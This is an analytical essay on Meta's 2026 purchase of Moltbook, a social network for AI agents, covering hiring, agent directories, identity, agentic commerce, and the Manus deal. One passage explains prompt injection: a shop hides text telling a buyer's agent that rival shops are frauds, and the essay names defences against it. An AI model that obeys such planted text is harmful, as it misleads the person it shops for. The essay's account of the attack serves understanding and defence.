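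## Early explanations: hiring, rivalry with OpenAI and a directory of agents

Reporters and commentators soon offered three main explanations for the purchase. Some thought Meta wanted to hire the founders. Others thought it was responding to OpenAI, which had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February. A third group thought it wanted a directory through which agents could find each other. All three could be true, since Meta might have hired the founders to build a directory that would help it catch up with OpenAI.

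### Hiring the founders

Sarah Perez of TechCrunch called the deal an acqui-hire. She reasoned that a company that makes its money from advertising has little use for a social network of bots, because advertisers want to reach people. She thought Meta wanted to hire people who enjoyed experimenting with groups of agents. TBPN Digest's *Meta acquires Moltbook* (2026) also called the deal a talent grab, for a division that was less than a year old and still needed people to turn its models into consumer products.

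Meta's conduct fits this reading. It opened its press statement with the team's move to MSL, gave Axios a date for the founders' first day, and told Moltbook's users only that they could stay for now. Schlicht also had some relevant experience. *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (Dada, 2026) reports that he had worked on autonomous agents since 2023.

Schlicht "didn't write one line of code" for the site, as The Keyword quotes him, but by early 2026 this was a weak reason not to hire someone. Steinberger, whom both Meta and OpenAI wanted, also had AI write much of his code. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he no longer reads the boring parts but still reviews anything that touches the database. Schlicht's real failing was that he didn't check Moltbook's database, which had a security hole. A company looking for an expert in secure systems would hardly have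 chosen him.

Schlicht's account to TBPN suggests that his strength was product design. He reasoned that agents have no use for pages and buttons, so he built Moltbook as a set of commands they could send directly, with a separate website for people to watch. For about three hours nobody joined, and he had to beg a friend to sign up his agent. Schlicht credits the growth that followed to the claim step, an identity check in which owners posted on X, because each post also advertised Moltbook to the owner's followers.

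Schlicht had also thought about the human audience. He compared the site to the television show *Survivor*, with the agents on an island and AI "producers" deciding where to point the cameras. This was meant to help viewers find the best conversations and share them on X or TikTok. Some investors had asked how he could stop owners from influencing their agents. He thought the question was stupid, because a million bots without owners would be boring to watch. An agent that had already worked for someone would bring some of that person's interests and personality to the site.

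A social media company might value these skills, and perhaps one of the ideas. Schlicht cited an argument by Brian Kim of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that Moltbook solves the "cold start" problem. A new social network is nearly empty, so its first members get bored and leave before others arrive. Agents don't get bored and can keep a discussion going until people join. TBPN Digest describes this as an active research question in Meta's advertising business, but Meta did not give it as a reason for the deal.

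However, one hit is weak evidence of skill. Schlicht said that success with consumer products was "lightning in a bottle". Steinberger praised him for having the idea so quickly and putting something out, but added that anyone could have made the site. He also gave some of the credit to his own software, OpenClaw, whose set-up process encourages owners to give their agents a character. He thought the posts would have been much more alike if the agents had all been plain ChatGPT or Claude Code. Steinberger is not neutral about OpenClaw, but he is probably right. If so, part of what made Moltbook entertaining came from OpenClaw, and Meta could not acquire that by hiring Schlicht and Parr.

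The price would be the best test of the hiring explanation. At the rate Facebook paid per engineer around 2011, two people would have cost $1 million to $2 million, although Meta was paying far more for AI staff by 2025. If Meta paid a few million dollars for Moltbook, hiring the founders would be enough to explain the deal. A price in the hundreds of millions would suggest that Meta saw something else in the site.

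Moltbook may also have had a recent investor to satisfy. One commenter in *Meta acquires Moltbook*, a thread that mmayberry started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, pasted a funding record that lists an early-stage venture investment in Moltbook on March 1, nine days before the announcement. The record omits the investor and the amount, and nobody in the thread confirmed it.

### Meta's attempt to hire Steinberger

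Meta tried to hire Steinberger, by his own account. Less than a week before he joined OpenAI, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had been talking to the big AI labs and that Meta and OpenAI seemed the most interesting. Zuckerberg had contacted him on WhatsApp to arrange a call, and they spent about ten minutes of it arguing over whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was the better programming tool.

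Zuckerberg then used OpenClaw for most of a week and sent Steinberger praise and complaints. So did a colleague whom the transcript calls "Ned", probably a mishearing of Nat Friedman, who led MSL's product work. Steinberger took their interest as a compliment and said that he "didn't get the same on the OpenAI side". OpenAI tempted him with computing speed instead. He could not give the figure, but told Fridman to think of OpenAI's deal with the chip company Cerebras.

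His condition for both companies was that OpenClaw stay open source. He was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month on the project, and after running a company for 13 years he did not want to start another.

Fortune (2026) dates Steinberger's decision to join OpenAI to February 15. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that he had spent the previous week in San Francisco with the major labs, had seen unreleased research, and had found that he and OpenAI had the same vision. He added that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI was already sponsoring it. Heath (2026), in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?*, cited unnamed sources who said Meta had offered him more money. Steinberger had already made millions from his previous company, the software maker PSPDFKit, so a higher offer may not have mattered much to him.

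Meta announced the Moltbook deal 23 days after Steinberger announced his choice. Perez suggested, half seriously, that Meta had lost Steinberger and so bought the site his tool had helped build. A Hacker News commenter had the same "pet theory" and attributed the purchase to Meta's fear of missing out.

The best evidence for this explanation is that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was personally trying to recruit Steinberger in February 2026. Steinberger belonged to the small group of people around OpenClaw, and Schlicht was its best-known member after him. If "Ned" was Friedman, the head of MSL's products had also spent a week with the program that most Moltbook agents ran on.

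But Moltbook was a poor substitute for what Meta had lost. Steinberger had built software that ordinary people could send to do their work, and he wanted to make a version that "even my mum can use". Moltbook gave such agents a place to talk. Buying it gave Meta no claim on OpenClaw, the program that Moltbook's members depended on and that OpenAI was paying to support. Two months before it lost Steinberger, Meta had also announced that it was buying Manus, which already sold a general-purpose agent. The rivalry can explain why Meta was in a hurry to hire people who understood agents, but it doesn't explain as well why Meta chose a forum.

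There is also no sign that OpenAI wanted to buy Moltbook. In early February, Sam Altman said at the Cisco AI Summit that Moltbook was maybe a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. The Star's *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) also gives his reason: he thought programs that could both write code and use a computer more generally were here to stay. Altman was about to hire OpenClaw's creator, so he may have had an interest in praising it.

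Altman dismissed the website but not the idea behind it. When he announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI, he praised Steinberger's ideas about agents "interacting with each other to do very useful things for people". The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* adds that Altman called the future "extremely multi-agent" and expected the work to become a core part of OpenAI's products. Meta and OpenAI therefore both expected agents to deal with one another, which would require some way for agents to find each other and decide whom to trust.

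### What a directory of agents must do

The directory explanation draws on Meta's own statements, as its press statement praised an "always-on directory" and Vishal Shah told staff about a registry that tied agents to their owners. eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots* called the deal a genius move because Meta had bought a team thinking about agent identity and discovery. MediaPost's *Why Meta's Moltbook Acquisition Changes All* went further and predicted that Meta would own infrastructure that other companies' agents would run on.

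Suppose that a pipe is leaking and you ask your agent to get a plumber for Thursday. Several local plumbers have agents that take bookings. A useful directory would have to do six things for your agent:

- Give each plumber's agent a lasting identifier, so that yours can recognise the one it dealt with last year.
- Bind that agent to an accountable owner, so that you know whom to complain to if nobody comes.
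- List what it can do, such as quote a price or book an emergency visit.
- Make it reachable, and quickly enough to matter when water is coming through the ceiling.
- Limit permissions on both sides. Your agent might be allowed to spend $200 and give out your address, but not your alarm code.
- Record conduct, so that your agent can avoid a plumber who often misses appointments.

A phone book handles reachability and little else. The harder jobs are permissions and conduct, because a mistake there costs somebody money.

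Perez had a similar system in mind when she wrote of an "agent graph". Facebook's "friend graph" is a network with a point for each person and a line for each friendship. An agent graph would have a point for each agent, and its lines would show how the agents are connected and what they may do on each other's behalf. These lines would have to hold more information than Facebook friendships, which run both ways and have few conditions. For example, your agent might let a plumber's agent see your free hours on Thursday without getting access to the plumber's calendar in return. Perez thought whoever ran such a system could decide which agents talk to each other and in what order, which would give Meta a new way to earn money.

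Moltbook had recorded a graph of follows, comments and replies. It could show which agents had reacted to each other's posts, but most comments got no reply, and a comment doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. Meta would have had to collect the valuable part of an agent graph from scratch.

### How much of a directory Moltbook had

Moltbook had built more of an identity system than its forum suggested. AgentBets, a guide for people who build betting agents, explains how an agent could use its Moltbook account to identify itself elsewhere. The guide doesn't mention Meta, so it probably describes the system as it was before the sale. The process had four steps:

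1. The agent asked Moltbook for a temporary identity token, which expired after an hour.
2. It showed this token to another service, for example a company selling election polls.
3. The service sent the token to Moltbook to check it.
4. Moltbook replied with the agent's name, the date it joined, its number of posts, its "karma" (a score based on other agents' votes), and whether a person had claimed it.

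The agent never had to share its permanent API token with the other service. This is much like the Facebook login that Schlicht told TBPN he wanted to imitate, and it gave Shah's "registry" some technical basis. According to HOL's *API Documentation*, a separate agent registry also indexed Moltbook's agents and could count their karma towards a trust score.

The site also had ways to find and contact agents. In a technical outline from the end of January, mjtdev describes a search that matched posts by meaning rather than exact words, and private messages that began only after a human approved the request.

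Set against the six jobs, Moltbook's record was mixed:

| Job | What Moltbook had | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | An account name and a permanent API token | Proof that whoever held the token was the original agent |
| Accountable owner | An optional claim through an X account, and an email address | Claims for most agents, and a check on who was behind the X account |
| List of abilities | A short description in the agent's own profile, and search | A standard list of tasks that other agents could rely on |
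| Reachability | Private messages, with a human's approval | Quick answers, because agents visited only at intervals |
| Limits on permissions | Approval of private chats | Limits on spending or on sharing personal data |
| Record of conduct | Karma and a count of posts | A record of whether the agent had done what it promised |

Karma was a particularly poor guide to how an agent would behave. An agent could earn it with funny posts about its owner, and anyone able to register thousands of accounts could probably have used them to vote. AgentBets suggests that a data company might give every agent basic data but require more than 500 karma for real-time feeds and more than 2,000 for historical data. However, an agent's popularity on a forum is little evidence that it pays what it owes.

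The identifier had a more basic weakness. ClawKit, a site that lists add-ons for OpenClaw, points out that Moltbook let anyone with an account's API token use the account, although having the token did not prove identity. Okta's *Agents run amok* describes how a stranger could have taken over a popular agent during the leak and used it to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in such warnings. The one-hour tokens would not have helped, because a thief with the permanent token could keep requesting new ones.

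A well-known method avoids most of this risk. The agent keeps a secret key on its own computer and uses it to sign each message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Forging a signature requires the secret key, which the website never holds, so a leaked database would not let a stranger sign as the agent. ClawKit lists an add-on that signs Moltbook posts this way, and bhoshaga published *moltauth*, a free login system for agents that uses the same method.

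Several people on Hacker News complained that Moltbook's test for AI users was useless because owners could tell their agents what to write. This is a serious problem for anyone studying how agents behave by themselves, but not for a directory, where agents are supposed to act on their owners' instructions. It makes no difference to a plumber whether you or your agent thought of calling him. But he needs to know who will pay, and he could not learn that from a claim through an X account.

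### Why Meta would buy what it could build

Companies had been working on the same problem without Moltbook. The best-known effort, Agent2Agent, is an open standard that Google published in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, which manages many shared software projects. An agent that follows it has an "agent card", a file stored at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and gets back progress reports and results.

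Agent2Agent is therefore stronger in Moltbook's weak areas, listing abilities and passing on actual work. But it does not specify who should keep a list of all the cards, and it has no scores for good behaviour. Other projects fill some of these gaps. BOTCHA, a service for checking AI agents, works with the GoDaddy-led Agent Name Service, which uses domain names to look up agents and prove who owns them. BOTCHA also supports Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, under which agents sign their requests to websites, and issues digital credentials that anyone can check without contacting BOTCHA.

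That last feature is the main difference from Moltbook, where every identity check went through Moltbook's own computers. Such a design lets the directory's owner see which services an agent visits, charge for checks, and remove agents. *Follow-up*, a post on the forum of the software company LangChain, gives a possible example of removal. It reports that an agent from AIBSN, a rival registry said to have opened four months before Moltbook, had verified status and 2,066 karma on Moltbook but lost its access five days before the acquisition. The post promotes AIBSN, and the reason for the cut-off isn't clear. Even so, any agent that relied on Moltbook for its identity would have faced the same risk, and a company with Meta's interests might see this control as an advantage over an open standard.

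Meta could have got such control without buying Moltbook, because the software was simple enough for other people to build versions of it as a hobby. A Hacker News user called neom tried Moltbook in its first days, found no proper check on agents, and built a check that required newcomers to write a small program within a time limit. He says he posted it two weeks before Moltbook announced its own.

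Directories are usually valuable for their entries rather than their software, since people consult the one that lists everybody. One commenter thought Meta had bought "the Rolodex of the AI proponents", meaning a contact list of enthusiasts. But the list was short by Meta's standards, and it identified owners by their accounts on X, which competes with Meta's Threads. Meta already had billions of accounts, including those of the businesses that advertise with it, and had run a login service for other companies' websites for well over a decade. It would surely want to tie agents to those accounts, and most of Moltbook's ownership records would then need replacing.

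The programmer Simon Willison was also doubtful. He wrote in the thread that the site asked owners to verify an X account and an email address, and that he was "not sure" this amounted to a registry worth buying.

This objection refutes the idea that Meta paid for a working directory, but it is weaker against the idea that Meta wanted to build one and hired two people who had already tried. The founders had learned from experience how to get owners to register their agents, and how an identity system fails when someone leaves the keys exposed. Meta could have built the software without them, but it might have taken longer to find a version people would use. On this view, Meta bought the company's product to hire its founders, and probably wanted them to build the directory.

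### Publicity, or a joke

Many programmers saw no strategy in the deal. By the day after the announcement, the Hacker News thread had 485 points and 101 comments, and much of the discussion was mocking. One commenter used the Chilean expression *vender humo*, "to sell smoke", which describes selling something that vanishes when the buyer takes hold of it. Another noted that Meta could easily build such a site and guessed that it had bought the name, which everyone had heard of. A third thought Meta bought anything that might become a threat.

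These commenters had no inside knowledge, and most were reacting to the Axios article. Their technical criticisms are often good, but they are evidence of Moltbook's quality, not of Meta's reasons for buying it. Commenters also disagreed about how much weight to give ridicule. One recalled that people had laughed at Facebook for paying $1 billion for Instagram, and another replied that people had been right to laugh at its spending on virtual worlds.

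Perez took publicity more seriously as a motive, and observed that the deal at least kept MSL in the news. The division had not yet released a model, so it had little else to show, and a small purchase would have been a cheap way to associate Meta with agents. But Meta did little to exploit the attention. It gave reporters two sentences and announced no product, and Shah's fuller explanation reached the public through a leak. The coverage was not especially flattering either. Even eWeek, which admired the deal, joked that Facebook had bought the first social network for agents and it already had a problem with fake accounts.

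## Early explanations: agents that shop and sell on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp

Other commentators expected people's agents to buy from companies' agents inside Meta's apps, and thought Moltbook's founders could help those agents find each other. The Keyword presented the deal as part of Meta's expansion of agents across its advertising and commerce products. Two days after the announcement, Bhushan (2026), in *Meta’s Moltbook Deal and Intensified Focus on Agentic AI For Ecommerce*, argued that Meta's real advantage had always been the billions of people who used WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger every day, rather than its AI, and that agents would let those people get more done there.

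Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent searches, negotiates or pays on behalf of a person or company. Zuckerberg had told Meta's investors about such plans before the deal, so this explanation is better supported than most guesses about Moltbook.

### What Zuckerberg had told investors

On July 30, 2025, the day he published his statement on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg told investors how he expected AI to make money. Business messaging was one of five opportunities he listed in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He believed that "every business will soon have a business AI", just as it has an email address, a social media account and a website. Meta was testing these agents in several countries and adding them to Facebook and Instagram ads and to shops' own websites. Someone who taps an ad for a lamp could ask the shop's agent whether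 it comes in blue.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (January 28, 2026), Zuckerberg said Meta's ads helped businesses find the right people, and new "agentic shopping tools" would help people find the right products from the businesses in Meta's catalogue. He wanted these tools to work in the feeds and in business messaging, and expected WhatsApp to become much more capable. He also thought much of an agent's value came from what it could see of a person's history, interests and relationships, which Meta knew unusually well.

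Use of the business agents was still small compared with Meta's audience, since WhatsApp alone had more than 2 billion daily users. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the same call that people were having over a million conversations a week with the agents, which were doing well in Mexico and the Philippines. By late March they were handling 10 million a week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Business AI Handling 10 Million Weekly Conversations*. The agents answered questions such as whether a product was available, and Meta planned to let them complete tasks inside WhatsApp during 2026.

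Zuckerberg spoke of finding products, but he did not say that an agent would pay for them or that a shopper's agent would bargain with a shop's agent. When an analyst asked where the long-term revenue would come from, he mentioned shopping among several things that excited him and apologised for the lack of detail.

Moltbook opened on the day of that January call, so Meta's plan for shopping agents can't have come from Moltbook. Meta could still have bought the site to help carry out the plan.

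Meta did not connect the purchase to agents that shop and sell. Its press statement and Vishal Shah's internal post contain nothing about shopping, sales or payments. The phrase "people and businesses" in the press statement could cover a shop's agent, but also one that sorts a company's invoices. The founders' work at Octane AI, which sold sales software to online shops, is better evidence of a link.

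### An invented example: a bicycle for under $200

Ana, who lives in Mexico City, wants a bicycle for her six-year-old's birthday on Saturday and will pay up to $200, including delivery. She tells her agent, which finds three shops that have their own agents and asks each for a price, a wheel size and a delivery date.

Shop A offers a bicycle for $179 plus $30 for delivery on Thursday, or $209 in all. Shop B asks $190 but can't deliver until next week. Shop C asks $212, with delivery on Friday. Ana's agent tells A and C that it has a cheaper offer elsewhere and asks them to do better. Shop A halves its delivery charge, for a new total of $194, and Shop C lowers its price to $199. The agent recommends Shop A, Ana approves, and the agent pays. The bicycle arrives on Thursday but is too big for the child.

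In March 2026, Meta and Moltbook had some of what this purchase requires:

| Step | What the purchase requires | What Meta had | What Moltbook had |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent for Ana | A program that can act for her in several places | Meta AI, a chatbot, and Manus, whose purchase it had announced in December | Nothing, since its members ran on OpenClaw |
| Discovery | Shops, stock and prices in a form that an agent can read | A product catalogue and the first business agents | Profiles and a search of posts |
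| Identity | Proof of whom each agent acts for | Accounts for people and businesses | An optional link to an X account |
| Negotiation | Fast private messages | WhatsApp and Messenger, with business agents that answered questions | Private messages, with long waits between visits |
| Authority to spend | Proof that Ana allowed this agent to spend this much | No announced system | Nothing |
| Payment | A method that the shop accepts from an agent | Payment services for people | Nothing |
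| Disputes | A rule about who pays for the agent's mistake | No announced rule for agents' purchases | New terms that made owners responsible for their agents |

Meta was far ahead of Moltbook in finding shops and talking to them. Moltbook's one real contribution was its attempt to link agents to their owners, which Meta could have done using its own accounts.

Neither company had an obvious way to establish an agent's authority. Shop A may know that it is dealing with Ana's agent and still not know whether she agreed to spend $194. If she later tells her bank that she never approved the payment, the shop could lose both the money and the bicycle. It would want a record, signed by Ana, that authorized the agent to buy one bicycle this week for up to $200. Krupesh Bhat, who runs the software company Melento, made a similar point to Bhushan. He said that platforms such as Meta would face problems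 of trust and liability until they could establish who owned an agent and what it was allowed to do. He also doubted that agents had much to learn from one another, because they could learn from the open web and from companies' own data.

Agents that negotiate must keep their price limits secret, a problem that Moltbook's public forum did not have. If Shop A's agent finds out that Ana can pay $200, it has little reason to offer $194. Each shop's agent must likewise hide the lowest price it would accept. If Meta ran all four agents, it would have access to every limit and would have to convince both sides that it did not share one side's limits with the other. Moltbook was a poor model for this because it had left private conversations between agents open to strangers.

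The rule for disputes affects sales. Under terms like Moltbook's revised ones, Ana would be responsible for the oversized bicycle her agent ordered, even if the agent never asked how tall the child was. The shop could reasonably refuse to pay for the return. After that, she might let the agent search but do the buying herself.

### What happens to an ad that no person sees

A good photograph in a Facebook feed may persuade someone who wasn't looking for a bicycle to buy one. An agent acting on instructions will give more weight to price, wheel size and delivery date than to the photograph. It can also read hundreds of offers in the time a person takes to look at one, so a shop would gain little by paying each time an agent loaded its offer. The shop would gain much more from being one of the few that the agent contacts.

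Meta could still charge the shops. It could sell them a high place in the list from which the agent chooses, charge them whenever Ana's agent opened a conversation with them, or take a share of the sale.

To compare the charges using invented figures, suppose that a shop now pays 50 cents for each click on its ad and sells one bicycle for every 40 clicks, so advertising costs it $20 per bicycle. Ana's agent produces no clicks, contacts three shops and buys from one. Meta could earn the same $20 by charging each of the three shops about $6.70 for the enquiry, or by charging Shop A a commission of about 10% on the $194. A shop might prefer the commission because it would pay only when it sold something, but Meta would then bear the cost of conversations that ended without a sale.

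Meta already made money from sales leads. Its click-to-message ads open a chat with a company, and Meta told investors in January that US revenue from them had grown by more than 50% in a year. Companies also paid for messaging on WhatsApp at an annual rate of over $2 billion, equal to only about 1% of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue. Meta later added commissions, and *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it was relying on these transaction fees to offset the cost of running Muse, its free personal agent.

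Zuckerberg said on the January call that ads would be by far the most important driver of Meta's growth for the next couple of years, and that new products would take time to matter at that scale even if they grew very quickly. Online shops had contributed more than any other kind of advertiser to the growth in Meta's ad revenue in the previous quarter, so there is little sign that Meta bought Moltbook in a panic about losing them.

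Users could lose trust in Meta if it charges shops for ranking. If Shop C pays for first place, Ana's agent might recommend the $199 bicycle over the $194 one. She can recognise and skip a sponsored post in a feed, but she can't notice a cheaper shop that her agent left out. When OpenAI launched a shopping feature in ChatGPT in 2025, it stressed that its product rankings were impartial, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Charging every shop the same commission rate would give Meta less reason to favour one over another. Meta would still earn nothing from shops outside the scheme, or if the agent suggested that Ana borrow her sister's bicycle instead of buying one.

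### OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the best-known test of buying through an AI system, had just gone badly. OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Meta confirmed the Moltbook deal six days later.

Instant Checkout launched in September 2025. A person asked ChatGPT for a product, looked at its suggestions, confirmed the delivery details and paid the shop without leaving the app. The shop then handled delivery, returns and complaints. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has millions of merchants, but few of them used Instant Checkout. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gives two counts, about a dozen from a press report and closer to 30 from Shopify.

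Shoppers did not take to Instant Checkout either. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that Walmart made sales about a third as often when people had to buy inside the chatbot as when they clicked through to its website. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said customers feared getting five separate boxes if they bought five things one at a time. Etsy, one of the first to join, also saw few sales, but ChatGPT sent useful numbers of visitors to its site.

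Shops wanted customers back on their websites, where they could apply coupons and loyalty points, check current stock, and suggest related products, such as a helmet to go with a bicycle. OpenAI said on March 24 that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

This was bad news for anyone who expected agents to handle payment. Instant Checkout required much less trust than Ana's purchase, since the shopper chose the product and confirmed the order herself, and people still preferred to buy elsewhere. It mattered less for the plan Zuckerberg had described in January, which was about finding products. Search Engine Land pointed out that if sales happen outside ChatGPT, ads shown while people look for products could become more important to OpenAI; Meta already made nearly all its money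 from ads.

Business agents might even address the shops' main complaint. A shop with its own agent on WhatsApp could keep offering coupons and helmets, because it would control its side of the conversation. That is a fair argument for an app in which shoppers' agents deal with shops' agents, but such an app wouldn't help a shopper who wants all her purchases in one box.

### Text written for the agent

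A seller can also try to trick a shopper's agent. Suppose Shop C adds a line to its product description, in white letters on a white background, telling AI agents that the other shops are frauds. Ana wouldn't see the line, but her agent might act on it, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the shop's description as one continuous text and can confuse the two. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Moltbook's members had faced the same danger from posts and the instruction files they fetched, but a shop has a more regular reason to try it, since each agent it fools may bring in a sale.

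Developers can limit the damage by putting some rules outside the model. If separate payment software refuses any charge over $200, a hidden sentence can't make the agent spend $2,000. The agent could still choose the worse bicycle or reveal Ana's limit to the shop.

Agents also make poor choices without anyone tricking them. In the autumn of 2026, the payment company Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with video games. Visa wants agents to pay with its cards, so it had no reason to understate their performance.

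### Forecasts and measured use

Articles about the deal often gave a large figure for the market that Meta might be entering. Bhushan cited a forecast by the consultancy Bain that agentic commerce in the United States could be worth $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, or up to 25% of all online sales. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), by the market research firm EMARKETER, forecast growth from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion in 2030, or about 15% of online sales. Both forecasts imply total US online sales of roughly $2 trillion in 2030, so they differ mainly on AI's share. Agentic sales would have to grow by almost 80% a year for four years to get from EMARKETER's 2026 figure to Bain's upper figure.

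Bain's figure is a consultancy's guess about a market that barely existed when Meta bought Moltbook, and consultancies sell advice to the shops that such forecasts worry. The size of a forecast also depends on whether it counts only orders that an agent places or every sale in which AI gave some advice. EMARKETER's $50 billion figure is for "AI-driven commerce" and probably includes many purchases that people completed themselves.

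AI agents still completed very few sales in late November 2026. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, according to Landymore, who cites the New York Times. That was about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe had processed over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a three-month-old technology and said that people who tried it seemed to come back.

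People used AI much more readily to look for products than to buy them. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reported that visits from AI services to US shopping sites rose 91% from the year before, while agents made under 1% of purchases. The growth in visits was from a low base, however. Wahba cites Bain's own November analysis, which found that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. He also reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

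Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives the most detailed count of what agents bought. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and can see the orders on its own network. It found 197 times as many agent orders in that holiday week as in the previous year's season. It does not publish the number of orders, and such a large multiple usually means the earlier number was very small. Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to November 29. The average agent order in the holiday season was $218, compared with $98 for people who bought directly. If Stripe's orders were about the same size, its $20 million came from roughly 92,000 purchases.

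Forter also found that 80% of agent orders in the last week of November went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent filled the cart and typed in the details as a person would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a standard set of commands that gives an agent direct access to a shop's checkout. Muse bought through ordinary web pages, so it did not need to find a shop's agent in a directory, bargain with it or check who owned it. The commentators of March 2026 correctly expected Meta to send agents shopping, but they mistakenly thought those agents would first need something like Moltbook.

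Meta could not have known in March how its agents would end up buying things. A drawback of ordinary web pages for Meta is that shops can block its agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A shop that runs a business agent on WhatsApp has chosen to let customers reach it there, and might accept their agents too.

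## Manus and Dreamer: one deal reversed, one licence with hiring

Meta already owned an agent that could navigate ordinary websites when it agreed to buy Moltbook, having bought the agent's maker, Manus, in late December 2025. On March 23, 2026, thirteen days after the Moltbook announcement, Meta also hired the whole team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people make their own agents. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026) cited all three deals as evidence of Meta's ambitions. Shopifreaks' *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer’s team and licenses its AI agent OS* (2026), a newsletter item for online sellers, linked Dreamer to Moltbook in the same way.

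The details of the Manus and Dreamer deals give little support to the idea that Meta bought Moltbook as one part of a larger product. The three deals look that way as a group because Manus could do the work, Dreamer could make new agents, and Moltbook could be where all the agents met. Such a product would be a good reason to buy a forum.

### What Manus sold

Butterfly Effect, the Chinese company behind Manus, started in 2022 with a browser extension that let people use several AI models through one interface. It raised $10 million in 2024 and turned to building an agent (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Manus launched in March 2025 by invitation only. Videos of the agent working through long tasks spread quickly, and people began reselling invitations.

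Users gave Manus a whole task, and it worked out the steps. It could browse the web and write a report on what it found, analyse financial data, or book a hotel room. Meta described it as one of the leading general-purpose agents and gave market research, coding and data analysis as examples of its work.

Manus had a proven business, which Moltbook did not. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of its launch. That figure is what its subscriptions at the time would bring in over a full year, so Manus had not yet earned that much.

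Manus had also tried to reduce its ties to China. In April 2025 it raised $75 million from the venture capital firm Benchmark and moved its headquarters to Singapore. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but that summer it closed most of its operations in China and laid off staff there.

### The purchase and the months inside Meta

Meta did not disclose what it paid for Manus, but press reports put the price at more than $2 billion, or about 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue. Meta planned to build the technology into its own apps and services. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's assurance that no Chinese ownership interests would remain after the deal. The Chinese government, however, turned out to care about where the technology and its makers had come from.

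Manus kept some independence at first. In February 2026 it launched personal agents that people could use entirely through chat messages. It offered them on Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) points out.

Meta also put Manus into Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to set up ads and track their results. This made sense because an agent that is good at data analysis could tell a shoe shop which of its ads had brought in the most customers. That job doesn't require interacting with other agents, so Meta's use of Manus doesn't help explain why it would want Moltbook.

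### How China reversed the deal

China's commerce ministry began reviewing the purchase in January 2026. According to the investor site Barchart, the Chinese authorities argued that the deal broke their rules on foreign investment and technology exports. Meta said it had complied fully with the law.

Export rules were a particular problem for a company like Manus. If engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the technology, moving the headquarters to Singapore would not change where it came from, and the move might itself count as an export. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's three founders from leaving China. That was harder for Meta to ignore than Beijing's opinion about a Singapore company, because the founders were part of what Meta had paid for.

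On April 27, China's top economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the Manus deal on national security grounds. Two days later, a JPMorgan analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg how important Manus was to Meta's plans for agents and where the deal stood. Susan Li, the finance chief, answered that Meta was "still working through the details" and had no update, according to Meta's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). She did not say how important Manus was.

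The separation began in June. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 11 that Meta had put up a barrier between its data and Manus's and told its staff to phase Manus out. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Eight days later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026), citing The Information, described a $2 billion buyback by early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent. The two reports may describe the same plan, with the founders raising half of the money. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would also have reversed its move to Singapore.

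On August 11, Manus told users that, as a result of the split, it would delete the data that "certain users" had generated since December 29, the date of Meta's purchase. It gave them until August 23 to make copies. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) notes that Manus blamed regulations "in specific parts of the world" without naming them. The rules could have been Chinese, or those of a country that did not want its citizens' data to pass from Meta to a company with Chinese owners.

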